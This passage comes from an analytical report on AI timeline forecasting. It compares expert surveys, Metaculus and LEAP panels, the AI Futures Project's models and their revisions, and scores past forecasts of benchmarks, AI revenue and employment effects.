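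Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. The average gives some weight to people with unusual views, who may be right, while the median protects the result from careless extreme answers. Averaging years instead of probabilities is clearly worse. Among respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the average was 1,310 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

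A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the pooled result hardly changed when Adamczewski used flexible curves that matched every answer exactly.

The choice of pooling method matters much less when few forecasters give extreme answers. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, using a simple average of its members' probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight, produced 30%, 63% and 82%. Analysts can run the same check on any set of forecasts. If two sensible methods give dates decades apart, the group has no shared view that a single date could represent.

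A pooled curve also does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from forecasters being unsure themselves and how much from their disagreeing with each other. A pooled 25% chance of AGI by 2027 could mean that every forecaster gives it 25%, or that a quarter of them are certain and the rest think it impossible. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated these two sources of uncertainty in LEAP's forecasts and found that each accounted for about half of the variation across all questions.

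Researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 671 people how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from a typical AI researcher's, and only 10% answered "a lot". Yet Adamczewski found that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048. He recommends publishing this range alongside any pooled date. The confidence interval around the pooled curve doesn't measure this disagreement, because it narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before.

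### Predicting the panel instead of the world

Nobody can check a forecast about AGI until long after the survey, and even then people may dispute whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will conclude. This makes the question easy to settle, but people can easily misreport the answers as direct forecasts about AGI.

The institute asked LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally stated that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and complete years of research in days or weeks. Critics, including titotal, objected that the panellists' answers are not probabilities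 of the scenarios.

One forecaster might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist would recognise it. Another might give the same answer while feeling sure that progress will be moderate, because they expect 23% of the panel to overstate it as rapid. The second forecaster gives the rapid scenario almost no chance, so the average answer cannot be read as the probability of that scenario. The phrase "best match" is also a problem, because anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose one of the three.

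The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns a single yes-or-no event: whether more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The replies are therefore real probabilities, but they are still about the panel's opinion. If experts are slow to accept that a system meets the definition, AGI could exist for years before a majority says so, and panellists who expect this delay should give later dates than they would for AGI itself.

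### Results that are old when they appear

AI Impacts published its December 2024 survey 21 months after collecting the answers. Until then, readers had to rely on a survey from autumn 2023, which put HLMI at 2047. It was still the newest large survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite when they reviewed the field in April 2026. Its respondents had answered before the first reasoning models appeared and before METR had published any time horizons.

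LEAP publishes much faster, but new results can make answers out of date even during a three-week survey. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, three days before the eighth wave closed, so anyone who answered in April could not have taken it into account. The model's 80% horizon of about three hours was already close to the median panellist's forecast for the end of the year.

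It is better to date a survey by when people answered it and list the main developments since then than to move its forecasts earlier by a guessed amount, since nobody knows how the respondents would have reacted to those developments. Metaculus is more useful for following recent changes, although its users are self-selected and its milestones are unusual.

### How far the dates have moved

The table gives 50% dates, with the time of each forecast in brackets, except in the last row.

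| Source | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (autumn 2023) |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (autumn 2023) |
| AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (autumn 2023) | About 2054 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | October 2042 (early 2022) | January 2026 (about a year later), then about 2027 (February 2026) |
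| Metaculus | AGI, harder criteria | 2060 (2020) | Mid-2030 (after May 2024), then 2031 (February 2026) |
| LEAP experts | AGI, assuming that most panellists agree it exists before 2100 | Not asked | 2050 (spring 2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Not asked | 2047 (spring 2026) |
| LEAP experts | Impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 7.86 (summer 2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the most likely cause of the 13-year shift for HLMI, since both came out between the two surveys. The survey's wider coverage does not seem to explain it, because Grace and colleagues found that including more venues had no notable effect on opinion. The question's format doesn't explain the shift either. Respondents who gave probabilities forecast a later date than the other group, but even they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 for everyone in 2022. However, two widely publicised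 open letters about AI risk also appeared in 2023, and the survey cannot separate their influence from that of the models.

Respondents probably changed their minds about full automation less than the 48-year shift suggests. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 curve, the probability takes more than seven centuries to rise from 50% to 80%. On a curve that flat, a change of a few percentage points in the probability can move the date by decades.

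*AGI Timelines* identifies the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the arrival of GPT-4 in 2023 as turning points in Metaculus users' forecasts. Part of the fall in their timelines seems to have come before ChatGPT, in early 2022, when researchers were finding that language models solve harder problems if they write out their reasoning. The forecasts have since moved slightly later, probably mostly because time has passed without a system that meets the criteria.

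The rise in LEAP's forecasts is the easiest to attribute to new evidence, because the same people answered both times. In the nine months between the waves, AI companies released much stronger coding models and their revenue grew quickly. The superforecasters had started with lower expectations than the experts, so they had more reason to revise their forecasts upward.

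## Combining the evidence and revising the forecast

Compute formulas, capability trends, reports from AI companies and expert surveys give different dates, so anyone who wants a single forecast has to decide how much weight to give each. The AI Futures Project documents this process unusually well, publishing its model, each author's preferred settings, the changes they then make by judgement, and the reasons for each revision. During 2025 it moved its forecasts about two years later, and it has since moved them earlier again.

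| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 | New model in which AI speeds up research less |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue as extra evidence |
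| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. It has to match a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times faster and have 30 copies each. The table therefore understates how much later the forecasts moved in December 2025.

### The model's three stages

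The AI Futures Model first estimates when AI will automate coding. In the original version, the team starts from METR's time horizon and guesses how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. It then estimates how much effective compute developers had at each point on the trend, and extends the relationship between compute and horizon to find the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. To turn this into a date, the team projects the leading company's chips and staff. The date moves earlier as AI takes over coding tasks and speeds up research, and later if growth in chips or staff slows.

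The second stage concerns what the team calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains, faster coding lets a company run more experiments, while better taste makes each one more valuable:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The default settings assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The team checked this assumption against a survey of 12 people. AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when its research taste matches that of the best human. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when it takes over coding, how quickly that taste improves with effective compute, and how soon a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress. There is little data on any of these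 three factors.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and a condition similar to Eth and Davidson's determines whether progress speeds up by itself. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let β measure how much harder software improvements become as efficiency rises. If only taste improves, then for successive doublings of uplift:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2<sup>β/m − 1</sup>

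Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the one before. But Lifland was very unsure of both values, and successive doublings became faster in 38% of simulations.

This stage ends with superintelligence, which the team defines as AI that, at nearly all cognitive tasks, is twice as far ahead of the best humans as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. The median simulation took five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own estimate was shorter, at two years, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

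### Five years later without much new evidence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then build superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

One of the two models published with the scenario gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder at median settings, assuming that each doubling of the time horizon came faster than the last. The December model gave December 2031. The team broke down the five-year difference:

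| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest item came mostly from mistakes in the old model. It assumed that doubling research effort would double the pace of software progress forever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated AI's contribution in the years before coding was fully automated. The team says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. An error of this size is a good reason to keep a forecast much broader than any one model's output.

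Both forecasters then adjusted the new results using their own judgement. Lifland moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. A similar adjustment had worked well before, when Lifland chose 2030 for the superhuman coder although the old model gave December 2028. Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder was less than five years away but distrusted that feeling, and added a year to the model's estimate of 2029. Kokotajlo also widened the distribution in both directions.

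When the only concern is unknown mistakes, widening a forecast's range is easier to justify than shifting its date, because the mistakes could make the forecast too early or too late. A shift needs a specific reason based on something the model leaves out, or the forecaster will count the same consideration twice. Publishing the model's date next to the adjusted one, as this team does, lets readers see later which was closer.

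### The parameter that moves the date by two decades

One of the December model's 33 parameters determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less time than the one before. In a research note for METR, Kwa pointed out that changing this parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The blogger titotal had criticised the same feature of the *AI 2027* model, and a reader of that critique found it crucial in the December model too.

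A simple extrapolation shows why, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026 and assuming that the first doubling takes five and a half months, as the team estimated at the time. The two right-hand columns use the horizons that Kokotajlo and Lifland originally thought an Automated Coder would need.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Date for a three-year horizon | Date for a 125-year horizon |
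|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10% shorter | 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Same length | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10% longer | 2036 | 2046 |

These rows are hard to tell apart with existing data. Three doublings take 16.5 months if they are all the same length and 14.9 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. A difference of under two months is easy to miss when the horizons are so uncertain, but it grows to years over the next dozen doublings.

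The team has a theoretical argument for doublings becoming shorter. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, which steady exponential growth can't achieve. A physicist objected in a discussion with the AI Futures Project that no finite system has an infinite horizon. A software engineer might spend ten years of a career writing software, so AI that can reliably do ten-year projects would already be superhuman. This is a strong objection to requiring a horizon of 125 years, and a team member called that figure "complete overkill" in reply to a similar comment from Kwa. But it does not settle whether doublings will become shorter before the horizon reaches ten years.

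The team also argued in its defence that the model uses the time horizon only to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and that other evidence could serve the same purpose. The team had not had time to build an alternative before publication.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa's alternative, which took about 15 hours to build, does without time horizons and research taste. It has eight parameters and follows the share of AI research that AI can do, f. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so quickly that only the human share takes time, which gives:

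uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

In Kwa's model, automating half the work doubles what researchers can do, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Faster research improves software, which raises effective compute and automates more of the work. Kwa cautiously assumed that doublings do not get shorter and that superhuman taste brings no special benefit. Even so, the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

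This result supports the larger model more than Kwa's criticism would suggest. A forecast of very capable AI in the early 2030s does not depend on infinite time horizons or AI with superhuman taste, although the faster scenarios do. Kwa concludes that reasonable models will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The simpler model has weaknesses too. Most of its settings are educated guesses, and Kwa doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. It may also underestimate how fast uplift grows. Kwa assumed an uplift of between 1.3 and 2 in January 2026. Even at the model's most favourable settings, going from an uplift of two to ten requires a 27-fold rise in effective compute. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, that would take about 15 months, or somewhat less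 as automation speeds up research. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift at Anthropic by October is right, both models underestimated the pace.

A small model is easier to check, and readers can see which assumption produces the date. Forecasters need a larger one for some questions, such as how much a limit on computing power would delay superintelligence. It makes sense to build the small model first and add a part only when it changes the answer or the decision requires it. If the larger model then gives a very different date, its builder should be able to say which added assumption caused the change.

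### Adding uplift and revenue

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier without changing the model's structure. New results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo now thought a shorter horizon would be enough. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to coding uplift instead, which addressed Kwa's main criticism. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

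months to Automated Coder = d × log<sub>2</sub>[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Here u is today's coding uplift, U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder is 32 | September 2028 |
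| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

Uncertainty about the endpoint now shifts the forecast by only a few months, compared with years in the time-horizon method. The main difficulty is measuring today's uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of METR's results, as close to a minimum, while Anthropic's staff had reported about 4.

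The doubling time is also doubtful, since it relies partly on two Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from comparing different groups and different statistics. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

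For the revenue method, the team estimated that a leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

Each author combined the three methods as a weighted mixture. If the methods give a 60%, 40% and 50% chance of the milestone by some date, and the forecaster weights them at 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined chance is 52%. Doing this for every date preserves the disagreement between methods, which averaging their medians would hide. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had already added a further method, comparing actual progress with the pace in the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier because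 of this comparison.

Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement deserves less weight than it appears to, because the same person guessed the settings for every method and the methods share assumptions about compute and research. The team acknowledged that it might have been biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before choosing settings. The authors still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo was 90% sure of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

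### From METR's estimate to a factor of 1.7

The factor of 1.7 comes from two figures in METR's assessment of Anthropic: the guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's capability index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the underlying rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards. The AI Futures Model needs AI's contribution alone, because it handles growth in chips and staff separately:

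AI-driven acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Dividing the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, as 1.9<sup>0.8</sup>, also gives about 1.7. The result depends far more on the inputs than on the formula. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress implies an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 to 2.6.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared METR's estimate with their August forecasts. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance that acceleration would reach 1.7 by November 2026. The estimate was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The team therefore tried several simpler methods and, separately, reran the model, keeping only the simulations that matched the estimate.

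| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
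| Full model, keeping only simulations with 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments substantially slowed progress. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The February date is the least convincing in the table. Filtering attributes the surprise to the model's settings and keeps its equations. If the equations are wrong, the remaining simulations contain the same error. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, so the result depends on how quickly acceleration built up as well as its current level. The team looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid some of these problems, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is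 not independent confirmation.

### How far one report should move a forecast

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later had doubts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the AI Futures Project gives AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. METR did not rule out extra compute for experiments as a cause. If experimental compute had reached twice its trend level, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for everything else. This explanation is plausible because a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute.

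Tadepalli also doubts the large uplifts that staff report. If research speed rises with the square root of headcount, making each researcher seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumption, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3. This understates the total uplift because the comparison is with an older AI model rather than with no AI, but it is a useful check on how much uplift has grown since late 2025.

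Another objection is that AI may master AI research well before it masters other work. METR's results mostly concern well-specified tasks, so they are weak evidence about how soon AI will match experts in fields where data is scarce or success is hard to judge. Someone can therefore accept a date of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and still expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI much later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He also argues that many should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress. A forecaster who had taken those statements into account should have revised their forecast less in November.

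The right size for a revision depends on how likely the same report would have been if the milestone were still far away. Suppose a forecaster gave a 15% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and thought a report like METR's had a 50% chance of appearing in that case. If it had only a 10% chance of appearing otherwise, the forecast should rise to:

(0.15 × 0.5) ÷ (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 47%

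If extra experimental compute or an unusual year could easily produce the same report, its chance of appearing otherwise might be 25%, and the forecast should rise only to 26%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why people who accept METR's measurements can disagree about 2027. Tadepalli's arguments favor the second calculation. The AI Futures Project's revision is easier to justify for a forecaster who already expected AI to automate research soon.

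Good forecasters can make large revisions in both directions. If they could predict which way they would next revise, they should make that change immediately. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 by that November. It would be more worrying if outcomes given only a 4% chance happened repeatedly, because that would mean the forecast distributions were too narrow.

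Forecasters can guard against overreaction by deciding in advance what evidence would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for an earlier date, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for a later one. By August the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already grown 3.5-fold.

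## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet check forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but many shorter-term forecasts about test scores, revenue and jobs have reached their deadlines. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities and sales would grow. The faster growth in abilities favours people who expect transformative AI soon. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by 2026, and so far they have been right, which favours people who expect transformative AI decades from now.

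### How to score a forecast

Scoring requires a settled question, meaning one whose answer anyone can look up. For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored 0.95. Experts had given it 8.6% and scored 0.84. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2% chance occasionally happen, so graders average over many questions.

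Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and if ranges they are 90% sure of contain the answer about 90% of the time. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) describes asking people for such 90% ranges on questions about AI. For the question of how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. People were similarly overconfident on the other questions.

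A similar test works for median dates. Over many unrelated questions, about half of the events should happen before the forecaster's median date. *AI 2027* followed its authors' most likely year, which was earlier than their medians, so they should have expected events to happen somewhat later than in the scenario.

Reviews published before a forecast's deadline can also mislead. If a forecast predicts a score for December and AI passes it in March, reviewers already know the forecast was too low. They can't confirm that a forecast was too high until December. Early reviews therefore overstate the share of wrong forecasts that were too low.

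### Abilities and revenue grew faster than expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives the longest interval between forecast and result. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have been resolved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four of these were about AI's performance on the Olympiad and on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts had given them 24.6%. Anyone who underestimated language models would probably have got all four questions wrong, so the mistakes are not independent.

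The same people overestimated climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the total was about 10,000. So their errors about AI don't reflect a general skepticism about new technology. Across all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule, but the result still supports starting from the trend and departing from it only for a specific reason.

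Forecasts made a year ahead were closer. Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the answers of 421 people with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
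| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The largest error was on revenue, which the forecasters underestimated even though most of them expected very fast progress. They started from a total of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the lower figure, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold. The error therefore came about equally from underestimating growth and from using an outdated starting point, which is much easier to check than growth is to predict.

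Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters doubted that AI could give people with only basic training meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

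In October 2026 Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some he had made as a LEAP panel member. The table combines his results with the time-horizon forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected that spring.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
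| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of the public, experts and superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most panellists', but still far too low. He says this was partly because he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he chose numbers halfway between it and the older, slower trend. He also wrongly expected progress to be closer to linear. On a steady exponential trend, a score rises from 10% to 20% in the time it takes to rise from 2% to 4%, but he had expected a rise from 10% to something closer to 12%.

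His later forecasts were better. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. He may have overcorrected on revenue, since his median forecast of $225 billion is more than twice the summer's level. Most of the forecasts in the table were for the end of the year, so it was easier to tell during the review which were too low than which were too high.

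Even specialists who follow the data closely have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's November results show a time horizon of about a working week, close to her 40-hour figure.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone had predicted. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, with a computer-checked proof, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize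 problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. On the broadest comparison, the surveyed researchers' forecasts looked "just right". Much of the recent error may come from the acceleration in 2024, so moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount could make them too early if progress slows.

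### AI 2027 and company leaders

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise that much, a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

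In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The February estimate depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

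By August, Lifland and colleagues were giving a range of 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. At least one of those was much too high, since the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5%, not the predicted 85%. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions. In the scenario, China's government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened. The scenario's level of public concern about AI was also far too high, at least on the survey question the team had chosen to measure it.

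The team graded its own predictions, which is a reason for caution, but it published each prediction and result so others can check them. Events have moved at three quarters of the pace the scenario predicted, but the scenario has still been more accurate than most forecasts from the same period.

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly so. Events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Some of their forecasts were further off. *2025 in AI predictions* includes predictions by Elon Musk with dates that were much too early.

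The six-to-18-month pattern is hard to apply to longer forecasts, because we can't tell from six-month predictions whether leaders are late by up to a year however far ahead they look, or whether everything takes up to three times as long as they predict. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two to three years. If leaders are late by up to a year, that should happen by 2029, but if everything takes up to three times as long, it could take until 2034.

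### Jobs and output have changed little

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the layoff count is only a rough guide to AI's effect.

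Effects are easier to see in particular occupations. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it.

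AI can progress rapidly while having small economic effects because it still assists with little of the world's work. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI at 5.7% at the end of 2025. If AI cuts the time those tasks take by a third, it saves about 1.9% of all working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is roughly 0.6% a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue of $105 billion a year is large for two young companies but equals only about 0.3% of US output.

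The share of work assisted by AI was still higher than most forecasters had predicted, at 5.7% rather than 4%. They were right that the effects would be small but underestimated how quickly people would start using AI. If that share and the time saved both keep growing, the national statistics could change within a few years.

### Why some forecasters still expect later dates

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did. They accept that its effects could be as large as those of the industrial revolution, which would make it transformative by this report's definition, but they expect those effects to take decades.

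*AI as Normal Technology*, like Sarma and colleagues, separates a new capability from the products built on it and from its economic effect. Narayanan's slides based on the essay also distinguish early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, from the later stage in which people and institutions change how they work. A better model speeds up only the start of this process. Hospitals still have to test a product, train staff and decide who is responsible for errors, which takes time even when the software is excellent.

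This argument does not depend on AI progress being slow, so the fast progress on benchmarks since GPT-5 does not refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggest that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

Software engineering is their best recent example. In September 2026 Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Companies still need engineers, although some people had expected this change to make them obsolete. Teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects other office jobs to follow the same path. People can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but they will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. The speed of that work will limit the whole process.

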